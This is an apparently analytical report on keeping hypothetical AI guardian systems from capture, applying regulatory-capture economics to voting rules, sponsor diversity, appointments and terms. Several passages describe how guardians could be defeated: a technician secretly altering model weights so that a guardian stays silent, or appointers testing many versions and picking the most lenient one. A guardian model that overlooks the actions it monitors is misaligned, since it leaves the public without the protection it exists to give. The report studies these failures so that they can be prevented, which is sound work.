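# Appointing, Funding, Training and Retiring AI Guardian Systems, and Keeping Them Independent

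## How overseers are captured, and when several are harder to capture than one

Capture means steering an overseer away from its mandate and toward the interests of the people it oversees, or of one party it depends on. Economists and political scientists developed the idea for human regulators. It also applies, with changes, to AI guardians, which are AI systems charged with detecting, reporting or blocking actions that would take control away from people collectively. No such guardian exists yet, so everything below about guardians is inferred from the human case.

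In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it runs mainly for their benefit. The article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, though readers have associated it with the term ever since. In Stigler's account, an industry wants something only the state can give: cash, a bar on new rivals, curbs on substitute products, or fixed prices. In return, it offers political parties the votes and resources they need. Each firm gains a lot and each citizen loses a little, so a refiner has good reason to fight for an oil import quota, while a citizen has little reason to find out about it.

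One striking piece of his evidence was that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, American states tended to set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads had long average hauls and so faced less competition from trucks. Those factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker still. More than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust".

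Stigler's practical advice has held up better than his regressions. Economists kept criticizing the Interstate Commerce Commission for favoring the railroads it regulated, which Stigler considered pointless. He argued that changing the commission's behavior would require changing its political support and rewarding commissioners for something other than their services to the carriers. For an AI guardian, the counterpart to such criticism is the model specification, the document that says how a model should behave and guides its training. A specification that demands impartiality may well shape the model more than criticism shaped the commissioners. But Stigler's point applies fully to the people who write the specification and run the training.

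### Evidence before the word

Stigler looked for whoever gained from a regulation and inferred that lawmakers had meant it for them. But every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that a generation of scholars adopted this loose standard, and they propose a stricter one. Whoever alleges capture should first offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. They should also show that the industry deliberately sought this shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

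Few famous cases of capture meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the new commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss argue that this letter, long quoted as proof of capture, records the prediction of a man with a stake in the outcome and doesn't show what the commission then did. The Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they question the evidence of the industry's action and intent.

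They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regulator, from weak capture, where special interests reduce the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. They suspect weak capture is common. Moss and Carpenter repeat in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same volume, that capture varies in degree and kind from one agency to the next. An overseer should therefore be repaired if it is weakly captured and replaced if the capture is strong.

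By this standard, a guardian that misses a dangerous action because its developers trained it badly has failed but has not been captured. A shift in a guardian's conduct might be easier to show than a shift in a human regulator's, because the governing body (the people or institution with legal authority over the guardian) could keep an old version and run old and new on the same cases. Proving intent would be just as hard as with a human regulator, because the intent would belong to people, and the evidence would be in their messages and contracts.

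### The price of silence

The formal theory of capture goes back to a 1986 model by the economist Jean Tirole, in which a principal sets the terms, an agent does the work and a supervisor watches the agent for the principal. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), a working paper published as a journal article in 1991, builds on this model, with Congress as the principal, a regulatory agency as the supervisor and a monopoly firm as the agent.

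The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress does not. A low-cost firm earns extra profit if it passes for a high-cost one. The agency investigates and, with some probability, learns the truth; otherwise it learns nothing. Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency's evidence is verifiable, so the agency can hide a finding but cannot invent one. The firm can therefore buy only the agency's silence, which is worth the extra profit that a truthful report would eliminate. This amount is the stake, *S*.

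Side payments leak on the way. A bribe carries legal risk, and an official would rather have the money than the dinners. In the model, one dollar's worth of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, where λ measures the leakage. The share that arrives is therefore *k* = 1/(1 + λ). The firm will spend at most *S*, so the agency can receive at most *kS*. If Congress pays the agency a reward *r* for a truthful report, over and above what it pays for an empty one, the agency reports honestly when

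*r* ≥ *kS*.

Take a stake of 100 and *k* = 0.4, so that each unit reaching the supervisor costs the agent 2.5. The reward must then be at least 40. At a reward of 39 the agent can match it for 97.5 and still come out ahead. At 41 matching would cost 102.5, more than silence is worth. (The numbers here and in the rest of the section are illustrative.)

Under this condition, the principal, Congress, can adjust three things. It can raise the reward, though that costs public money. It can make side payments lose more of their value in transfer: if *k* falls to 0.1, a reward of 10 is enough. Or it can shrink the stake, which Laffont and Tirole put first. In their solution, Congress gives a firm that seems to have high costs weaker incentives to cut them than it otherwise would, because this leaves less profit for a low-cost firm to protect by posing as a high-cost one. The weaker incentives reduce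 efficiency even though no bribe changes hands, since Congress has made bribes not worth offering. An observer therefore can't learn much from a clean record about how much efficiency is lost to the threat of capture.

The first of two refinements that matter for guardians concerns threats. *Regulatory Capture*, a review of the field by Dal Bó (2006), includes models of coercion as well as bribery. Suppose the agent can also inflict a harm *h* on a supervisor who reports. The reward must then cover both the bribe and the harm, *r* ≥ *kS* + *h*, so a harm of 30 raises the required reward in the example from 40 to 70. The agent can make threats at little expense because it may never have to carry them out if the supervisor gives in.

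Two opposed interest groups pressing the same agency may not cancel each other out. Laffont and Tirole model a firm and a group of environmentalists who dislike its pollution. Like the firm, this group gains when Congress stays ignorant, in its case because ignorance leads to lower output. The two become "objective accomplices", and better-organized environmentalists end up raising the firm's profit. This result depends on the assumption that Congress cannot shut the firm down. If it can, the environmentalists' strength may well hurt the firm. Still, giving a guardian two backers who are hostile to each other may not make it balanced, because both might prefer a guardian that sees less.

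### When the supervisor is a model

Laffont and Tirole list the ways an industry can influence an official: bribes, the hope of a later job, personal friendships, a quiet life free of public criticism, and favors to politicians who have power over the agency. A model has no bank account or later career, so bribes and job prospects are much less effective, and friendship and the quiet life probably matter little. Favors to those with power over the overseer remain just as effective, so pressure moves to the guardian's sponsors, meaning the parties it depends on to appoint, fund, develop or host it.

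The capture condition still applies if "supervisor" means the guardian together with its sponsors. Laffont and Tirole allow a similar reading of their model, in which the "agency" represents an agency plus the congressional committee that oversees it. The difference is that the captor can choose whom to win over. For example, a member of the governing body might lose 60 by going along with the captor, while a technician who can alter the model might lose 15. With *k* = 0.4, winning over the member costs 150, which is more than a stake of 100 justifies, but winning over the technician costs only 37.5. Paying the governing body well therefore doesn't prevent capture if the captor can pay less to win over someone with access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

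Altering an AI guardian also raises the stake. A human official bribed to stay silent must decide again the next time, and may refuse, raise the price or confess, but an altered model stays altered, as does every copy of it. Suppose a guardian reviews fifty decisions, each worth 100 to the captor. One hidden change that silences it on all of them is worth 5,000, and the reward needed to keep the person able to make that change honest rises from 40 to 2,000. Few employers offer that much for good behavior. It is more practical to catch the change sooner. If outside tests would expose it after five decisions, the stake falls to 500 and the required reward to 200.

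By the same arithmetic, the advice to shrink stakes works only against some captors. Splitting a large grant of authority into small steps, each reviewed separately, helps against a captor who must bribe a reviewer at every step, but not against one who has captured the model itself.

### Splitting the overseer

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that dividing a regulator can itself work as a commitment against capture. All the regulators in the model would take a bribe, but each has less discretion to abuse because the regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring are divided among them. The result holds when regulators make offers that the firm accepts whatever its private characteristics. Competition between the regulators then makes honest reporting cheaper to secure.

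Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that silence is worth either 100 or 40 to the firm, depending on a fact that only the other regulator can discover. A single regulator who knew everything could demand up to 100 when silence is worth that much. A regulator who doesn't know that fact, and wants an offer the firm is sure to accept, can ask for no more than 40. With *k* = 0.4, the reward needed to keep this regulator honest drops from 40 to 16. This result depends on the regulator being cautious as well as uninformed, so it doesn't hold for one who would demand 100 and risk losing the deal if silence is worth only 40. It also doesn't hold if the two regulators pool what they know, because together they can then demand as much as a single informed regulator.

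A plural arrangement, in which several guardians are governed separately so that no single one has the last word, works differently. The guardians all watch the same thing, and the protection comes from redundancy. If *m* of the *n* guardians must agree before an action is blocked, a captor has to leave fewer than *m* honest guardians to prevent blocking, and so must control at least *n* − *m* + 1.

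The number of guardians a captor must buy also affects the price of their silence. If a captor must buy *c* guardians, and each would give up a reward *r* by staying silent, the total cost is *cr*/*k*. The guardians stay honest when this exceeds the stake *S*, so each guardian's side only needs a reward above *kS*/*c*. The table shows the results for five guardians, a stake of 100 and *k* = 0.4. It also assumes that a captor has a 10% chance of capturing each guardian, and that each guardian wrongly objects to a harmless action 5% of the time, all independently.

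| Guardians that must agree to block (*m*) | Guardians a captor needs to prevent a block | Reward needed for each | Chance the captor gets enough | Chance of blocking a harmless action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 0.00001 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 13.3 | 0.0086 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 1 | 40 | 0.41 | 0.0000003 |

Requiring unanimity to block is the worst choice against capture. Five guardians who must all agree are easier to defeat than one guardian alone, because the captor needs to capture only the weakest. Letting any single guardian block looks far safer against capture, but it would also stop almost a quarter of harmless actions (last column). Laffont, in *Multiregulation and Development*, draws on work by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz to describe the choice between ways of organizing decision makers as a trade-off between accepting bad decisions and rejecting good ones.

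A majority rule also protects against captors who want to cause a block, for instance to stop a lawful government from acting. Causing a block takes *m* guardians, so when *m* = 1, a captor who controls one guardian can block everything. With five guardians and *m* = 3, a captor needs three guardians either to cause a block or to prevent one, and no other value of *m* requires at least three for both.

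The rewards in the table work only if each guardian's side is paid for its own truthful report. If payment depends on the block succeeding, a sponsor who believes the captor already controls three of the other guardians expects no reward for holding out, and the price of capturing the remaining guardians falls sharply.

### One sponsor behind several guardians

Everything in the table depends on independence. The chance of 0.0086 for a captured majority is the sum of three cases: exactly three guardians taken (0.0081), exactly four (0.00045) and all five (0.00001). Now suppose that all five guardians rely on one sponsor, and that a captor has a 5% chance of taking that sponsor and, through it, every guardian. The total becomes

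0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058,

nearly seven times as high. Adding guardians hardly helps. With nine of them and a majority rule, the independent part of the risk falls almost tenfold, to about 0.0009, but the total only goes from 0.058 to 0.051. Cutting the chance of capturing the sponsor from 5% to 1%, with the original five guardians, brings the total down to 0.018. Money spent on a sixth or seventh guardian would do more good if it went to protecting, or replacing, whatever the first five have in common.

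A shared sponsor does less damage when it backs only a minority of the guardians. If it backs two of the five, someone who captures the sponsor still needs one of the other three, and the total probability of capture is about 0.022. If it backs three, capturing the sponsor gives the captor a majority, and the probability returns to 0.058, the same as if the sponsor controlled all five. This suggests that in a plural arrangement no single sponsor, of any kind, should be able to reach *n* − *m* + 1 guardians. For five guardians under a majority rule, the limit is two guardians per sponsor, so every essential input needs at least three separate suppliers.

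The market for AI barely offers that. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), a blog post on governments' use of AI, describes an industry in which the cost of computing, the need for data and the scarcity of talent favor a few rich laboratories. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google as the vendors a government would likely turn to. The post gives no market shares, so it supports only a general claim about the market's shape. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Three is just enough for five guardians if the companies are separate, but their ownership makes that doubtful. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All three investors also rent out cloud computing, so a guardian's host may hold a stake in its developer or in the developer of a rival guardian.

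There are fewer suppliers to choose from further down the supply chain. In mid-2025, according to prue, the vast majority of advanced AI work ran on processors from one company, Nvidia. A chip supplier would struggle to make a guardian favor anyone, but a supply interruption or a flaw in the chips' built-in software could disable several guardians at once. If blocking an action takes three active votes, a captor could prevent a block by disabling enough guardians to leave fewer than three. If the governing bodies counted a silent guardian as an objection, a captor would gain nothing by switching guardians off, but an ordinary outage would halt whatever the guardians oversee.

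A single intermediary could also undo the benefit of using models from different laboratories. prue points to contractors such as Palantir and Anduril, which fit AI models into the systems of defense and security agencies and are established in several of them. If one contractor installed and maintained five guardians built on different laboratories' models, the five would still share a sponsor.

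From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Department of Defense required that at least two plants be able to make any critical electronic component, and prue recommends a similar policy for AI processors. Two suppliers protect well against a shortage but not well enough against capture, because with five guardians, one of the suppliers must supply at least three, which is a majority.

A third independent supplier of guardians costs money, and probably costs most where suppliers are scarcest. *Separation of powers and development* (Laffont and Meleu, 2001) reports a similar result for human institutions. In its model, separating powers lowers the cost of preventing collusion and is worth more in developing countries than in rich ones, but the conditions that make it more valuable there also make it more expensive to set up. A government that wanted a third supplier might have to accept a weaker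 AI model, or pay for years to bring a new developer up to standard, during which it would be that developer's main sponsor.

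## Who selects a guardian

The limit of two guardians per sponsor has to apply to appointers as well as suppliers. It is harder to apply to appointers because appointing an AI takes more decisions than appointing a person. A president who names a judge picks someone who already has a character, an education and a record. For an AI guardian, somebody has to choose the model, the rules it follows, the examiner who certifies it as fit, and the people who are accountable for it.

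In practice, officials choose a model by buying one. They pick a developer and a base model, the general-purpose system that the developer adapts to the job. Whoever drafts the tender can write requirements that only one bidder meets. The base model also keeps habits from its original training, including any it learned from its developer's own specification, and the guardian's specification has to work with those habits in place.

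Whoever writes that specification decides which actions count as taking control away from people, how much evidence justifies an alarm, and who receives it. Even if others can amend the document later, they start from the first writer's version. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* calls for specifications written for government use that set out the desired behavior in many edge cases, and for wide public agreement on a minimal set of constraints. Forethought admits that it is hard to decide what a model should refuse, since a model that refuses too much is of little use.

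A certifier tests the finished system and decides whether it may take office. The closest current proposal is for commercial models. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US standards body that would test models before release, with a pass eventually required for deployment in the country. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, objects that the proposal is modeled on Wall Street's industry-funded self-regulator, so the companies being tested would administer their own accountability. A certifier that can reject all but one of the candidates can also, in effect, choose the guardian.

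The governing body's members are people, so the familiar rules for appointing overseers apply to them directly. If they also choose the developer, the specification's author and the certifier, anyone who gains control of their appointment gains control of the whole selection process. If other people make those choices, the governing body may be legally responsible for a guardian that someone else has already shaped.

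### Rules for choosing human overseers

In the United States the president nominates federal judges and the heads of many agencies, and the Senate must consent. How well this checks the president depends on which party controls the Senate. In 2016 an opposing majority kept a Supreme Court seat empty by refusing to hold a hearing for the nominee. A year later a majority of the president's own party abolished the 60-vote threshold that had let a minority block such nominations, so a Senate controlled by the president's party can now approve nominees with little scrutiny.

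Requiring a supermajority prevents a legislature from simply approving the government's choice. In Germany, each chamber of parliament elects half of the Federal Constitutional Court's judges by a two-thirds vote. No governing coalition normally has that many votes, so the large parties take turns proposing candidates the others can accept. But a supermajority rule also lets a minority block appointments. Spain's parliament needs a three-fifths vote to renew the council that appoints senior judges, and when the council's term ended in December 2018, the two main parties took until June 2024 to agree on a new one. Deadlock would be a serious problem for an AI guardian, since the people it would watch may prefer a vacancy.

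The Spanish body is a judicial council. Many countries created such councils to stop ministers from controlling judges' careers. When judges elect most of the members, the profession can become closed and protect its own. Election by politicians lets them keep their influence through a body that looks more respectable. Poland switched from the first method to the second in 2017, when the governing party passed an ordinary law that let the lower house of parliament, instead of judges, choose the council's fifteen judge-members.

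In Italy, the president of the republic names five of the Constitutional Court's fifteen judges, parliament elects five by supermajority, and the senior courts elect five, so no one institution can fill a majority of the seats. This design has lasted since the 1950s, but parliament left one seat empty from November 2023, and more vacancies followed. By the time parliament elected four judges in February 2025, the court was down to eleven, the minimum it needs to sit. The three appointers are also not fully separate, because parliament, joined by regional delegates, elects the president.

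Some boards choose their own successors, as those of many foundations and private universities do. An outsider can't pack such a board by winning an election. But the founder's choice of the first members influences the board for decades, and nobody outside can correct a board that has drifted from its purpose or that recruits only people who agree with it.

If the people who select a guardian are chosen by lottery, anyone hoping to capture it can't know in advance whom to influence. Stanger recounts that in 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry used a text-message lottery to recruit 447 citizens, matched to the population, to discuss how platforms should deal with scam advertisements. Support for compulsory algorithmic transparency fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the trade-offs. This probably means both that ordinary people think carefully when asked and that whoever prepares the briefing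 has a lot of influence.

A small body chosen by lottery can also be unrepresentative by chance. If 40% of the public supports the governing party, its supporters have a 27% chance of holding a majority on a body of nine drawn at random. The chance is 15% for a body of 25 and about 2% for one of 101. The members of a guardian's governing body would need technical knowledge too. Drawing lots only among qualified people solves that problem, but it gives control over the selection to whoever decides who is qualified.

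### Protected posts attract loyalists

Most advice on independent institutions concentrates on protections that apply after the appointment: long terms, secure budgets and limits on dismissal. Together these make up formal independence, the protection that the law gives an overseer on paper. Most of the evidence suggests that this protection makes governments more likely to appoint their friends, although it might be expected to obstruct such appointments or make clear that interference is no longer acceptable.

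The best evidence on regulators comes from *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016), which traced the careers of about 700 people appointed to the top of more than 100 agencies in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. It counted appointees as tied to a party then in government if they had held office for it, run as a candidate, worked as a political aide, been a member or, in a handful of cases, been described in the press as close to it. Such ties were more common where the law gave agency leaders more protection, as measured by an index. In the least protected fifth of appointments, 14% of appointees had ties, compared with around 20% in the middle three-fifths and 35% in the most protected fifth.

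The pattern holds after controlling for country, agency size and age, and other factors. The predicted chance that a government ally gets the job rises from 3% at the bottom of the index to 26% or 28% at the top, depending on the model. The odds of having government ties were nearly three times as high for agency heads as for other senior appointees, which fits the idea that parties care most about the posts with the most control. The number of institutions able to veto government policy made no visible difference.

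Three cautions apply to this study. The share of appointees with party ties varies by country, from half in Austria to none in Denmark or Finland. A party tie doesn't prove that someone will do what the party wants. The index rates an agency as more independent when its leaders have long terms and are hard to dismiss, but also when parliament appoints them instead of a minister. Because parliaments may simply know more party people, the study can't separate the effect of protecting office-holders from the effect of changing who appoints them.

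*(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) provides a second test, using 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020. It scored each appointee's independence from 0 to 1 using biographical ties to the government, press reports from the time, and a survey of academic economists in each country, 262 of whom replied. The legal independence of central banks rose sharply over the period, but the independence of the people appointed did not. The two were unrelated across the whole sample.

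Once a government had given its central bank control over monetary policy, stronger legal protection for governors went with *less* independent appointees. The estimate is large. A rise of 0.1 in the index of legal protection was associated with a change in appointee independence about 0.19 points lower than before the reform. Ioannidou and colleagues borrow the term "seesaw effect" for this. If a reform removes one means of control without changing politicians' aims, they use another.

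The effect was weaker in countries that were joining the European Union or were under an International Monetary Fund program. Outsiders who can withhold something valuable seem to restrain appointers better than domestic law does, which is a reason to give a foreign or international body some part in choosing a guardian.

Who replaces a central bank governor can affect inflation. Economists had long used governors' turnover rate as a rough measure of political interference. *Replacing a “Disobedient” Central Bank Governor with a “Docile” One* (Vuletin and Zhu, 2011) used data from 1972 to 2006 to separate governors who left early from those who served out their terms, and successors who came from the executive branch from those who did not. Only early exits and replacements by government allies raised inflation.

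*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000. After politically motivated changes, interest rates fell and inflation rose. Economic growth also picked up for a while, which helps explain why governments are tempted to make such changes, since they enjoy the growth first. Long-term inflation expectations rose only when the new governor also held unorthodox views. Ioannidou and colleagues warn that the causation may be reversed, because governments may appoint loyalists when inflation and debt are already a problem.

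Governments sometimes want a strict overseer. A country that needs foreign investors, for example, may gain from a regulator they trust. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) use a model of elections to ask when politicians have reason to appoint suitably tough central bankers. A government might likewise want a credible guardian to reassure its rivals. But that motive fades as the government's need to reassure them declines, and it is weakest once the government has something to hide.

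The studies agree that when an overseer is protected from dismissal, a government that wants to capture it has more reason to control the appointment. Suppose a friendly overseer is worth 10 a year to a government, and dismissing an unfriendly one would bring bad publicity equal to a loss of 5. If the government can dismiss the overseer, control of the appointment is worth at most 5, because it can replace an unfriendly overseer with a friendly one. If the law protects the overseer for nine years, control of the appointment is worth up to 90. The stronger the protection, the more the overseer's independence depends on the selection rule.

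### Interviewing a model

Human appointees can disappoint the people who appoint them. When Robert Badinter became head of France's Constitutional Council in 1986, he told his friend President Mitterrand, who had appointed him, that he now had a duty of ingratitude toward him. Appointers have to guess how a person will behave in office, and people change once they have a secure post and a reputation of their own.

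It is much easier to guess how a model will decide. An appointer can give each candidate thousands of invented cases, including ones that closely resemble the appointer's own plans, and see which candidate objects least. Twenty versions of a model might differ only slightly in how lenient they are toward the government. If their leniency follows a bell curve and the appointer measures it well, the most lenient version will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, or more lenient than roughly 97% of such versions. The appointer can do this without bribes or hidden code, and the chosen model may pass every public test of competence.

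This is an inference from how selection works, and no one has observed it in a guardian. It suggests a fairly easy defense, in which the certifier sets a standard and the guardian is then drawn by lot from all the versions that meet it. On average, the appointer would then get an ordinary candidate. The certifier would also need a record of every version the developer made, because otherwise the developer could choose among them in private and submit only the ones it chose.

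### Albania's AI minister

Albania has already given an AI a seat in its cabinet. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) reports that on September 11, 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that a virtual assistant called Diella would become minister for public procurement and assess bids for state contracts. Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Diella isn't a guardian in the sense used here, because its job is procurement and it has never had the power to block anyone. But its appointment shows what happens when one office controls every choice.

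Rama selected it. AP reported at the time that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft. AKSHI runs the state's digital infrastructure and, as the Tirana Times notes, comes under the prime minister's authority. The agency also awards many contracts itself.

Within months, the authorities put AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* describes a case against eight people over the agency's tenders, in which prosecutors allege that a criminal group used violence and took hostages. By August 2026, prosecutors were accusing senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders in the group's favor and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). None of these accusations involves tampering with Diella. Alfapress' *New York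 Times*, an account of the American newspaper's report on the affair, raises the worry that the makers of such a system could program it to overlook some evidence of corruption.

The same account quotes an academic who points out that the government has not interfered with the investigation. Selection rules may be part of the reason. An eleven-member council, not Prime Minister Rama, appoints the special prosecutors investigating AKSHI, and prosecutors elect six of its members. The AI minister meant to stop corruption in tenders, by contrast, was housed within AKSHI, the agency under suspicion.

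Diella has survived the scandal, but its main job, evaluating tenders, remained a plan for at least its first year. In August 2026 IntelliNews still described this as something Diella would eventually help with. In October the economy minister said that procurement would begin using AI that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026). In November Diella, still with the title of minister, presented a new model of centralized purchasing in a video, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. 24 Orë adds that Prime Minister Rama has since announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to work beside Diella in the new system. Because both assistants owe their place to Rama, adding the second does not make them harder to capture.

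### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tried to limit its investors' power to choose its directors. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect some of the directors. The number they elect was to grow with time and fundraising, reaching a majority of the board within four years. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

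The trust picks people who supervise the managers who build the models, so its influence on Claude is indirect. Still, trustees whose only power is to appoint could choose the members of a guardian's governing body in the same way.

The trust has the weaknesses one would expect of a self-perpetuating board. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the design turned out badly, which is reasonable for an experiment, but it gives investors the final word whenever enough of them agree. Stanger argues from the example of Facebook's Oversight Board that when a company sets up the body meant to check it, the company also controls that body's remit and lifespan. The board had more than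 $200 million behind it, yet Mark Zuckerberg did not consult it before he rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025. A trust that appoints directors has more legal power over a company than a board that reviews posts, but a guardian should still be set up by someone other than the party it watches.

### Five guardians, five appointers

Finding five founders is hard. Stanger rejects even universities as governors of AI, because they increasingly depend on the large laboratories for computing power and research credits. She prefers civil society, particularly public libraries, since local boards already run them. The arrangement below uses more conventional appointers. As before, three of the five guardians must agree to block an action, so anyone who captures three can act without being blocked.

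| Guardian | Who appoints the governing body | Who supplies the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of government | Lab A |
| 2 | Parliament, by two-thirds | Lab A |
| 3 | Judicial council | Lab B |
| 4 | Auditor general | Lab B |
| 5 | Lottery among citizens | Lab C |

The plan passes the test of two per sponsor, since no appointer has more than one guardian and no laboratory has more than two, but it can still fail. Suppose anyone who controls a guardian's governing body or its base model can control the guardian, and a governing party also has leverage over one laboratory, perhaps as its largest customer. The next table shows how many guardians that party could control.

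| What the governing party holds | No laboratory | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Also two-thirds of parliament | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Also a simple majority that elects the auditor general | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The same majority, able to rewrite the judicial council by ordinary law | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

(In the top two rows, the auditor general's appointment needs the opposition's consent. The bottom two rows assume a simple majority in parliament, short of two-thirds.)

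The bottom row shows the Polish route. A party with 51% of the seats can get its three guardians without a two-thirds vote, because it controls their appointers. Five appointers amount to only two or three independent ones if one party chooses several of them, so the designer has to check at least who chose each appointer. One way to protect the auditor's independence is the British rule that the prime minister can nominate the comptroller and auditor general only with the agreement of the chair of parliament's public accounts committee, by convention an opposition member. The judicial council's composition needs to be fixed in a constitution that an ordinary majority can't amend.

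In the top row, a party that holds only the head of government's office reaches two guardians if its friendly laboratory is A, and three if it is B. Each laboratory supplies the same number of guardians in both cases, but one of Lab A's is a guardian the party already has. Counterintuitively, then, if the government relies on one developer, that developer should build the government's own guardian, and the guardians with other appointers should come from elsewhere.

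Certifiers should be limited in the same way. A single certifier for all five guardians could reject the candidates for three posts, leaving only two guardians at work, which is too few to block anything. If each certifier handles at most two guardians, the arrangement needs three certifiers. Specifications are easy to overlook because five governing bodies may each write their own but all start from the same template, which gives the template's author influence over all five guardians.

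Party politics can also defeat a rule that gives the opposition a say. Marginal Revolution's *AGI and the division of powers within government* asks who in a state would get to use a powerful and scarce AI, and whether a party that wins the presidency and both chambers would have a monopoly over it. For countries like Britain, it asks which legal entity counts as the opposition, and whether someone might found a small party just to gain access. A governing party could similarly sponsor a friendly group on the opposition benches to get its own candidate for auditor approved. The rule would be harder to cheat if consent had to come from the largest party that voted against the government in its last confidence vote.

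## How long a guardian serves, and who can remove or retire it

Staggered terms limit how much a government gains from choosing who fills a secure post, because the choices come up one at a time. For example, the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven seats with 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years. The president nominates the governors and the Senate confirms them. A president therefore gets two scheduled appointments in a four-year term. The fourth, which would complete a majority, comes only in the eighth year in office.

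The schedule is designed for governors who serve their full terms, but most leave early. If they left after seven years on average, a seat would open every year instead of every other year, and a president could fill a majority in one term. A replacement serves only the rest of the departing governor's term. This keeps the schedule intact but can give a replacement who hopes for a full term a reason to please the president. Lisa Cook joined the board in 2022 for the last two years of Janet Yellen's term, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), and President Biden nominated her for a full term a year later. A guardian's charter could require appointers to choose a deputy along with each member of the governing body. If a member resigned early, the deputy would serve out the term, and the current appointer would not get an extra appointment.

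### What the term should belong to

If models held the seats, staggered terms would not stop a new president from quickly appointing a majority. Developers release better models at least once a year, and a guardian that falls far behind the systems it monitors is not much use. Suppose seven guardian models each serve for a year, with replacements evenly spaced. If every replacement counts as an appointment, a new president picks a majority in about seven months and all seven within a year.

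Forcing models to serve long terms would be worse. A model appointed in 2012 for a 14-year term would only now be finishing, and that year's breakthrough AI system only labeled photographs. The people it monitored would also have had 14 years to learn what it failed to detect.

The term should therefore apply to the people on the governing body. They could serve long, staggered terms, as Federal Reserve governors do, and changing the model would be one of their decisions. The risk would then come from updates to the model. A charter might allow an update without formalities if the new version decides 99% of test cases as the old one did. But a 1% change every month can add up to 12% in a year, and someone who controls the updates can influence which cases change. Each version has to be compared with the last one that passed full certification, and once the two disagree too often, the new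 version should go through the whole selection process again.

That comparison is possible only if somebody has kept the certified weights usable. The weights need their own retention period, at least as long as anyone might want to question a decision the model made.

The charter, however, should have no end date. Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States, a forerunner of the Federal Reserve, run out in 1811. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend the Second Bank's charter. Neither bank's opponents had to dismiss any directors, because a charter with an end date lapses unless the legislature acts to renew it. It would be safer to require a public review every ten years or so, with the guardian continuing unless the legislature votes to end it.

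### Two rulings on one day

A long term gives a guardian little protection if the appointer can end it at will. In the United States, Congress relied for 91 years on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision, to prevent this. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Roosevelt gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his pay. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that the commission assisted Congress and the courts and exercised none of the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection.

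In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter challenged her firing, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases under them and sues companies, sometimes for billions of dollars. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that all of this is executive power, that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that the president must be free to fire anyone else who uses it.

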